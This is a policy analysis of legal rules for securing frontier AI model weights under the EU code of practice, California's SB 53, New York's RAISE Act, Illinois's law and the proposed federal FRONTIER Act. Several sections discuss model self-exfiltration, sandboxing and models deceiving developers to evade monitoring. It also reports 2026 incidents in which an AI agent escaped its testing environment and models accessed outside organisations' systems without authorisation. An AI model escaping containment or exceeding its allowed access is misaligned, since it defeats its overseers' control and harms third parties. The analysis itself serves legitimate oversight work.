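To guard against insiders, the developer checks the background of employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably gain, the ability to read or change the weights. It also trains staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour, confines models in sandboxes, and examines training data for signs of tampering. Background checks won't reveal an employee whose debts or loyalties change after hiring. The final part of the list partly makes up for this with periodic integrity tests, for example by offering an employee a staged chance to break the rules.

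That final part covers checking that the other measures work. It includes outside security reviews, frequent red-teaming (hired or in-house specialists attack the company's own systems), public rewards for people who report flaws, a secure channel for those reports, and software that monitors every network and device for intruders. A security team must respond to the alerts.

### How much "as appropriate" leaves open

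The phrase "as appropriate" qualifies five of these measures: encryption in transport and storage, confidential computing, outside reviews, red-teaming and the rewards for finding flaws. The sentence on encryption oddly combines "always encrypted" with this qualifier. A natural reading is that encryption is the rule and an exception needs a good reason.

The discretion probably matters most for confidential computing. Running a very large model across thousands of chips inside sealed areas is much harder than encrypting files on a disk, and a developer could argue that the technology is too slow or too immature for its systems. It would still have to find another way to prevent unauthorised access to the weights during use, because the qualifier applies to the measure, not the objective.

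Developers have a second way to avoid outside security reviews. The objective is independent validation "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a large laboratory with a strong security department could conclude that it needs no outside review. This is a weakness in a system that relies so heavily on developers' own accounts, because the companies with the most valuable weights are also the best able to claim expertise.

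The code does limit these judgements. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to mitigate the risk, which is stricter than the everyday meaning. A recital adds that appropriate measures will often have to match the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Under either passage, a developer would have a weak case for skipping confidential computing merely because it was expensive.

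### The list beside RAND's levels

Appendix 4 doesn't correspond to any one of RAND's security levels. The table lists some of the appendix's measures with the levels at which Nevo and colleagues place the same or similar safeguards.

| Safeguard | RAND level | Appendix 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | SL1 | Listed |
| Encryption keys in a dedicated system | SL2 | Listed, on a hardware chip |
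| Interface that makes copying hard | SL3 | Listed |
| Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval | SL3 | Not listed |
| Two independent layers of security | SL3 | Not listed |
| Confidential computing | SL4 | Listed, "as appropriate" |
| Limit on how fast data can leave | SL4, through hardware | Given as an example, in any form |
| Integrity testing of employees | SL4 | Listed |
| Vetting of investors | SL4 | Not listed |

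A company could therefore adopt some SL4 safeguards and still lack parts of SL3. The most serious omission is a rule requiring shared approval, which would stop an administrator, or someone using that administrator's account, from copying the weights alone.

However, the listed measures are only a minimum. A signatory must also meet its Security Goal, which has to cover OC3 attackers, the class SL3 is meant to stop. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, could therefore find that a laboratory needs shared approval to stop a corrupt administrator, even though the appendix never mentions such approval. A developer might not accept that reading.

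### The RAND level in an earlier draft

The code's third draft, which the Commission published in March 2025, committed signatories to meet at least RAND's SL3, or an equivalent, to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers below the state level. It also mentioned SL4 and SL5 as higher goals. The final text names no level and mentions RAND's study only as an example of guidance that a developer may cite when explaining its measures.

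The chairs' statement does not explain the change, referring only in general terms to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" over several rounds of drafting with companies, civil society and independent experts. Some reasons are easy to guess. RAND had not designed its levels for compliance. A level set by a private American research organisation would also have been an awkward basis for showing compliance with EU law, since the EU cannot control whether RAND revises or abandons it. Companies may also have objected to a fixed minimum.

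The change matters little for defence against criminals, because the glossary still describes the OC3 attacker and omits only the label. Removing the draft's reference to SL4 and SL5 matters more, because those levels are meant for defence against states. Without them, the code has no scale for comparing laboratories' defences against foreign intelligence services. Numbered levels would also have let outsiders compare companies quickly, although the numbers would have been hard to verify.

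### What the developer tells the AI Office

The code requires documentation so that a developer's choices can be challenged. Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office. Under Measure 7.3, the report describes the Security Goal and every security measure in place, and explains how the measures meet the goal and how far they match international standards or other guidance such as RAND's. The signatory must justify any substitute for a measure in Appendix 4. It also attaches any available reports from outside security reviewers, where confidentiality allows (Measure 7.4).

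The AI Office receives this document unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The public sees at most a summary, from which the company may remove anything that would weaken its security or reveal commercial secrets. Under SB 1047 the state would have had to ask for the full version, whereas in the EU it goes to the regulator automatically. The AI Office will therefore hold detailed descriptions of how the leading laboratories guard their weights, so its own security matters too.

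The timing of the report is a weak point because a model could be on sale for three weeks before the regulator reads how the company protects the model. A signatory may send the report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report need only justify the release and describe important changes in the risk landscape. For its most capable models, a developer normally updates the report at least every six months.

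A company must produce a Model Report when it releases a model, so a powerful model that it uses only internally may never have one. The AI Office would then have to rely on the company's Safety and Security Framework, which outlines the protections planned for each capability tier, or ask the company for more information.

### When the thief is the model

The EU code (Samwald et al.) explicitly covers model escape, which SB 1047's final security clause no longer mentioned. It includes "model self-exfiltration" in its definition of insider threats, so every Security Goal has to cover a model that copies its own weights as well as human insiders such as a bribed employee.

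The matching measure is a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine where a model can run code without reaching the rest of the company's systems. The developer can use another method if it reduces the risk equally well. Several measures aimed at human thieves also help here. Rate limits slow outgoing copies, and alerts flag unmanaged devices, whether a person or a model is doing the copying.

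If weights get out, a signatory must report it to the AI Office within five days of learning, or suspecting with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved (Measure 9.3). The definition covers access to the weights in their secure storage as well as their transfer, whether by the model or by an unauthorised person, so the company need not wait for proof that a full copy has left. It must also send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The five-day deadline is longer than SB 1047's 72 hours, but the requirement covers more cases, and both depend on someone noticing the incident.

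### Who signed

The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 6. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers were not on the list.

A developer that does not sign the code is not bound by its detailed list of measures but must still comply with Article 55, and the regulator will probably use the code as its point of comparison even for Meta, which refused to sign. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers to have signed the code by now or to be complying with its chapters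 in another way.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), order a developer to correct a failing or take a model off the market (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). It can evaluate a model when the documents are insufficient or when its panel of scientists raises an alert about systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the developer must then provide access, including to source code. These powers are better suited to testing a model's behaviour than to inspecting a data centre, so for weight security the AI Office will probably depend mostly on what developers write and what their reviewers report.

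The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Unlike a court applying SB 1047's fines, the Commission can fine a developer without any harm or theft, provided the developer broke the rules intentionally or through negligence. It could fine a laboratory for weak protection before any theft, or order improvements. A theft does not by itself prove a violation, because the protection may have been adequate.

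The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, and developers of models with systemic risk received additional requests about Article 55. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that only some developers of the most advanced models had received the security questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with some companies and did not need to ask them all. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she described the main concern as how developers prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and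 then impose a fine.

Two incidents in the summer showed that containment can fail. An OpenAI agent got out of its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing the broadcaster Euronews, reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen told the Commission's scientific panel on 9 October that one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The panel was holding a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents that day, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

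Both incidents were intrusions into other organisations' systems, not thefts of weights. They are still relevant to weight security because a sandbox that lets an agent reach the internet may also let it reach its own weight files.

The investigation has raised a legal question that matters even more for weight theft. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model reaches the market, and lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that this puts the laboratories' testing beyond the AI Office's reach. If they are right, the Commission could not penalise a company for leaving a finished but unreleased model poorly guarded. SB 1047 would have covered that period. The Commission's best reply is that recital 114 refers to managing risk across a model's entire lifecycle, which the code's signatories have accepted includes development before release. But a recital cannot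 override an article, and the code is voluntary, so it is uncertain whether the Commission could penalise a signatory that broke only its promise to protect weights during development.

The AI Office also has few people for the work. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. The code's chairs had asked for 100 in the safety unit. A small team can send out questionnaires, but it takes specialists to judge whether a laboratory's substitute for confidential computing is as good, and the laboratories are hiring the same specialists.

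*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. The period would start again after each of six kinds of investigative step, up to a limit of ten years. Under such rules, a developer that overstated its defences in a 2026 Model Report could still be fined in the 2030s if a theft or a whistleblower revealed this.

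## California, New York and Illinois: publish your security practices and follow them

After vetoing Senator Wiener's SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach it summed up as "trust but verify". In July 2025, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was turning his pending Senate Bill 53 into a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. Newsom signed this milder bill on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

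New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that reuse most of SB 53's wording, including its clause on model weights. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws together a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

All three laws require developers to disclose their security practices. Unlike signatories of the EU code, developers don't have to show a regulator that those practices are good enough.

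### The clause on weights

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a "frontier AI framework", which documents its protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, the seventh of which is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025, as published in the AGORA legislation database).

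"Transfer" covers a hacker who copies the files and an employee who sends them to a friend. "Modification" covers an intruder who alters a model without taking it. The word "unreleased" excludes published models, as it does in the 2023 voluntary commitments.

The clause does not specify any controls, such as encryption or background checks. Unlike SB 1047 and the EU code, it does not specify a class of attacker either. A developer in California could describe defences that would stop only amateurs and still satisfy the clause. Another item on the list requires the developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, but not to adopt any particular one.

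SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a very capable model and $400 million in revenue therefore has no duty to describe how it protects the weights, even though they would be just as useful to a thief. SB 53 drops the training-cost threshold that was in SB 1047.

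Partly trained models may also fall outside the clause. The framework has to cover the developer's "frontier models", and SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing already used to train it, so a copy saved at 6 × 10^25 operations arguably isn't one yet. But the law clearly covers models that a company uses only internally, while it is still disputed whether the EU's AI Act does. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

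### How a broken promise becomes a violation

California's Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, without showing that anyone stole anything. This is stricter than SB 1047, whose fines would have required harm, theft of property or an imminent danger. For example, if a company's framework promises that two people will approve every export of weights from its secure servers, letting one administrator approve an export alone breaks the law, even if that administrator is honest.

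It is hard to think of conduct that would break a framework that promises only "robust, industry-leading safeguards". How much the state can enforce therefore depends on how precisely the company writes its framework.

A developer can also change its framework, and SB 53 does not prohibit changes that weaken security. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. For up to a month, the version on its website may therefore describe stronger security than the company now practices.

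The public may not see the full security section, because SB 53 allows redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Some redaction is sensible, since a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. The redacted passages are probably binding too, because the developer must comply with the whole framework, not just the published part.

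SB 53 gives the state no power to inspect a laboratory, so the state relies heavily on insiders to report violations. The law bars retaliation against employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents when they report a violation to the Attorney General, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A security engineer who guards weights would normally qualify. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

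A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than SB 1047 would have allowed and 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the framework requirement.

### What became of the duty of care

SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty to take reasonable precautions. In the bill's findings, which explain the reasons for the law, the Legislature says that it intends to create more transparency, but that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The Attorney General can't sue a developer for ignoring a finding. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same sentence, and the Illinois act has no findings.

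Ordinary negligence law still applies, because SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place. If someone used a stolen model to injure a person who then sued the developer, the court might consider whether the developer had followed its published framework when deciding whether it had been careless.

### The three laws compared

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed a first version in 2025 and then replaced nearly all of it. The governor signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the new version adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead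 of $30 million.

The New York details below come from the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois details come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
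| Revenue, for the framework duty | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Security wording | Describe how the developer "approaches" practices to secure unreleased weights | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" them | Same as California |
| Weight thefts to report | Only those that result in death or bodily injury | Only those that result in death or bodily injury | Only those that result in death or bodily injury |
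| Deadline for reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
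| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

The words "in detail" in New York's law may turn out to be the most important difference for weight security. All three states can penalize a developer for failing to publish a compliant document. In New York, the Attorney General could argue that a framework with two vague sentences on weights is not detailed enough to comply. That argument would be much harder to make in California or Illinois.

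New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law and make rules. The office can consider new reporting and publication requirements, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks. A rule on how much detail the security section needs would fit this power fairly well. But the office may only implement the law, which is about disclosure, so it probably could not require particular controls, such as a limit on how many people can access the weights.

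From 2027, large developers must also file a statement with New York or Illinois before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in that state. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. Ownership has some bearing on theft because a foreign government could use an investment to gain influence over staff or access to systems. RAND includes investor vetting in SL4, but neither law requires the developer or the state to vet the listed owners. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

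### Thefts that nobody has to report

All three legislatures used the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied all of a laboratory's weights but nobody had yet been killed or injured, the laboratory wouldn't have to tell any of the three states. The 24-hour deadline doesn't change this, because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

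The developer would have to report the theft if it later learned that someone had died as a result. By then the thief might have been running the model for years on private machines, where the developer can't see how it is used, and it could be almost impossible to link the death to the theft.

Unlike SB 1047 and the EU code, the state laws require reporting only after an injury. This weaker requirement is hard to justify in a regime built on disclosure.

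A model that copies itself out may fall within the definition more easily. Another category, which doesn't require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A laboratory might therefore have to report its own model's attempt to copy itself out but not a successful theft by a spy.

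The narrow definition will also limit what the states learn. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of reported incidents every year from 1 January 2027, and New York and Illinois follow in 2028 and 2029. These summaries will probably include few thefts of weights.

### The Illinois audit

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. A company that first crosses the thresholds after the Illinois requirement takes effect has 90 days before it applies.

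The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. The act doesn't mention expertise in computer security, although auditing weight protection mostly requires it.

The main benefit of the audit is that someone outside the company can read the unredacted framework, along with other materials the auditor reasonably needs, and compare the redacted security commitments with what staff do. If the framework limits access to the weights to fewer than 50 people, the auditor can count how many have it. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the framework and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy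 of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, who could use it as the basis for a penalty.

The act also addresses an objection to SB 1047, that spies could gain access through the auditor. A developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can forbid the auditor to take notes or remove material.

However, the auditor measures compliance with the act, and for weights, the act requires only that the developer describe its practices and follow them. A company that promises SL2 protection and delivers it should pass, even if its model is valuable enough to justify a major state operation to steal it. The auditor can recommend better ways of ensuring compliance, but it is not required to judge whether the promised defences are good enough. An audit makes a promise more credible mainly when the promise is precise.

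### Is disclosure the right place to start?

The case for disclosure rests on uncertainty about which policies work. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an evidence dilemma in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed. They argue that SB 53 eases the problem because companies with the technical expertise design their own practices and publish evidence about them, giving the state what it needs for later rules. They don't regard SB 53 as the final stage, and they want California to make sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The report discloses that some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

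The argument is strong for defences against states, on which RAND's experts disagreed, but much weaker for basic measures such as multi-factor authentication, about which there was little left to learn.

It also assumes that disclosure will produce evidence, but disclosure produces the least evidence about security, because developers can redact the details and most thefts fall outside the reporting rules. Outsiders can learn from the frameworks what companies say they aim for, but not whether their security works.

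The usual objection is that a company can comply by making weak promises. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, dropping safety and liability provisions. The duty may also encourage companies to be vague, since each specific commitment adds to what they can be penalised for breaking. Before these laws, a developer could promise a lot with little legal risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the evaluation organisation METR, found that every company policy it studied promised to secure weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves.

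Two things probably limit the damage. A company that weakens its framework must publish and justify the change, which gives journalists and rivals something to criticise. And because penalties are capped at $1 million, a specific promise carries little legal risk for a company of this size. But the cap also means that the penalty alone won't persuade anyone to spend tens of millions on better security.

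### The first year of enforcement

Only California's law was in force in 2026, and no penalty under it is publicly known. Its main test that year came in July, when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state did not consider the break-in serious enough to require a report under SB 53, and that Wiener thought Newsom should have signed the original bill. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

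The clearest example of the disclosure duty at work came in September, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing new models without the risk assessments, including on loss of control, that it had committed to publish. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's view that this may have broken SB 53. The group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had made a specific public commitment that outsiders could check. Outsiders could rarely check commitments on weight security, because the relevant facts are inside the company.

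At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office was already formally investigating the Hugging Face incident, served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the subpoena seeks more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Bonta said that developers who fail to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks should be legally accountable, and that his office would determine whether OpenAI had failed. The investigation concerns what the models did to others, but OpenAI's answers could show how well it contains them, which also matters for securing the weights.

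California's politicians have begun to look beyond disclosure. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. In December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow the development of AI and manage its risks with "speed limits", according to *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (CBS News, 2026).

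## The FRONTIER Act: letting a federal agency set the minimum

The state laws let each developer decide how well to guard its weights. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would keep the state laws' disclosure duty but have a federal agency set a minimum for what developers must promise. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more members from each party.

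### How a disclosure duty could become a minimum

Like SB 53, section 4(a) of the bill requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer carries out nine tasks, including "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". On its own, this clause would let a developer promise very little.

Section 3(b) is the new part. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, must issue regulations "establishing minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks". The regulations must address every item in section 4(a), including weight security, and the Under Secretary must review them at least once a year.

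If the Under Secretary required two people to approve any export of weights from secure servers, each large developer would have to write that rule into its framework. Because developers must comply with their frameworks, a company that let one administrator export the weights alone would break federal law. Under SB 53, a company can avoid that risk by leaving the rule out of its framework.

The Under Secretary may not be able to go that far. The bill defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, so a minimum for frameworks can reasonably mean a minimum for the protocols themselves. But section 4(a) requires only "information relating to how" a developer secures its weights, and a company could argue that the agency may regulate only how much it discloses. The broader reading seems better, since rules about disclosure alone would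 hardly need yearly review. Still, since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the Under Secretary's own view would not settle the matter.

The drafting also leaves a gap in enforcement. The penalties apply to violations of section 4, which does not expressly require a framework to meet the rules issued under section 3. A court would probably treat the rules as defining what section 4 requires, because the rules would otherwise have little effect, but one added phrase would remove the doubt.

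### How much the bill leaves to the agency

The bill does not specify which attackers a developer must be able to stop, list any controls, or require protection to be "reasonable" or "adequate". The Under Secretary could adopt something like the EU code's list, require RAND's SL3, or tell each developer to set its own security goal. A rule requiring a few paragraphs on encryption and access would probably also satisfy the statute.

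The agency would have 180 days to publish a proposal, take public comments and explain its final choice. The safety and security chapter of the EU code took nine months to draft. Developers would have to publish their first frameworks a year after enactment, which would give them about six months to adapt to the rules, or less if the agency was late.

### Which companies it covers

Like the state laws, the bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it counts later fine-tuning towards the total. It sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates. A developer must pass both tests to reach a tier.

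| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report incidents; publish a report on each new model |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a framework; yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether protections are adequate |

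The spending test covers companies that state laws do not. A start-up with $400 million in annual revenue has no framework duty under SB 53, but it would have one under the FRONTIER Act if it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years. A laboratory that had spent several billion but sold almost nothing would still have no framework duty, however valuable its weights were to thieves.

The Under Secretary can raise these thresholds but cannot lower them. The bill requires the agency to consider advances in algorithms and hardware, which usually reduce the computing needed for a given capability. If a dangerous model could be trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the agency could not extend the rules to it unless Congress amended the law.

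### Audits and licensed verifiers

The yearly compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. It would be more useful under the federal bill if the framework had to meet a demanding minimum.

For very large developers, the bill adds independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by the Under Secretary. They would judge whether a developer's framework and practices are adequate, which no state auditor has to do. To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit an assessment plan. It may subcontract part of the work to specialists, and would probably need to for weight security.

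The verifier reports to the agency and the developer at least every six months and recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to state what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether it thinks that is enough. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a theft.

Verifiers apply a weak test for security. They accept protections if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company could argue that a model expected to speed up medical research is worth a substantial risk of theft. Because the test compares total benefits with total risk, verifiers do not have to consider whether a cheap extra safeguard would reduce the risk further.

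Verifiers would have mixed incentives. They could lose their licence if models they had approved proved inadequately protected, unless they had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored them. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Developers would face no automatic penalty for rejecting a verifier's advice, though the agency's rules could make some corrections compulsory.

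If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, including until the laboratory puts particular security measures in place. Such an order would be hard to justify before anyone had tried to steal the model's weights, because the risk has to be imminent.

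### Reporting a theft before anyone is hurt

The bill's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration. Unlike the state definitions, it does not require a death or injury. A laboratory would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe someone had copied its weights, even if the thief had done nothing visible with them.

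This duty covers every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that hid a theft for 100 days past the deadline could owe up to $100 million. Daily penalties would also apply to a breach of the framework, so developers would risk much larger penalties than under SB 53.

Taken literally, "unauthorized access" also covers an employee who opens a weight file without permission but copies nothing, so the agency might receive many trivial reports. That is a smaller problem than never hearing about real thefts, and the Under Secretary could deal with it through guidance.

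### What changed from the June draft

According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), the bill grew out of one part of a much broader proposal. Obernolte and Trahan had released that proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in early June as a discussion draft, which invites comment and has no formal status. The draft's clause on weights is identical to the bill's, but many of the surrounding provisions differ.

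| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that need a framework | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in three years |
| Rules for frameworks | Rules "necessary to carry out" the section, with optional content; power expires after three years | Minimum requirements within 180 days, reviewed yearly; no expiry |
| Judging whether protections are adequate | Licensed verifiers for all large developers | Licensed verifiers for very large developers only |
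| Deadline for reporting a weight theft | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Federal report on weight security | Yes | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Money for the agency | $100 million a year authorised for 2027 to 2029 | None authorised; registration fees cover only the cost of registration |

The June draft would have let the Commerce Department regulate the "minimum quality" of published documents and set "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for reducing catastrophic risk. That wording is clearer than July's about the department's power over substance. But the draft did not require the department to use that power, and the whole section would have expired after three years.

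The draft addressed weight security most directly in the federal report. Within a year, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, would have described the physical and digital protections around the weights of highly capable models and judged whether they were sufficient. The draft gave the GAO no new power to enter laboratories, so the report would have depended largely on what companies agreed to show, although Cybersecurity Dive described it as an audit. It could still have given the rulemaking agency evidence for its rules. The July bill has the GAO study only the market for verifiers.

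Dropping the June draft's whistleblower protections also matters, because enforcement would depend partly on insiders, as it does in California. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* called them the draft's best-thought-out provision and noted that the July bill still invites confidential reports from the public. Employees could make such reports, but the bill would not protect them from being fired for it.

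### What would happen to state law

Opposition to the June draft centred on a provision that would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, joined by unions and consumer advocates.

The July bill's override of state law is narrower but permanent. States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting, and the bill counts theft of weights as an incident. The sponsors argue that uniform national standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress moves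 at tech pace* reports that the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would displace. The word "new" leaves some room to argue that California's law would survive, since it is already in force.

A state law like SB 1047 might survive the July bill, because a requirement to protect weights reasonably, or to use specific controls, regulates security itself rather than disclosure, auditing or reporting. The bill could therefore displace states' disclosure duties while leaving states free to impose stronger duties to secure weights, which its sponsors may not have intended. The June draft would have blocked a law like SB 1047 as a regulation of model development. Both versions preserve laws of general application, including ordinary negligence law.

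The override also has no separate start date, so it would presumably apply from enactment, while the first federal frameworks would not be due for a year. Developers might therefore have no enforceable duty to publish a framework in any state for up to a year.

### The case for delegation and the case against

The main argument for giving the job to an agency is that security requirements go out of date. Changing SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have required a vote of the legislature, whereas the Under Secretary could add a control after a new kind of attack without waiting for Congress. An agency can also hire people who understand key management and insider threats, subjects few legislators could write sensible rules about.

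A second reason is that companies should not set their own standards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal published in November, criticizes letting developers decide which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It would have federal agencies publish AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each, modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used for dangerous pathogens. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would specify in advance that safeguards must increase with the danger.

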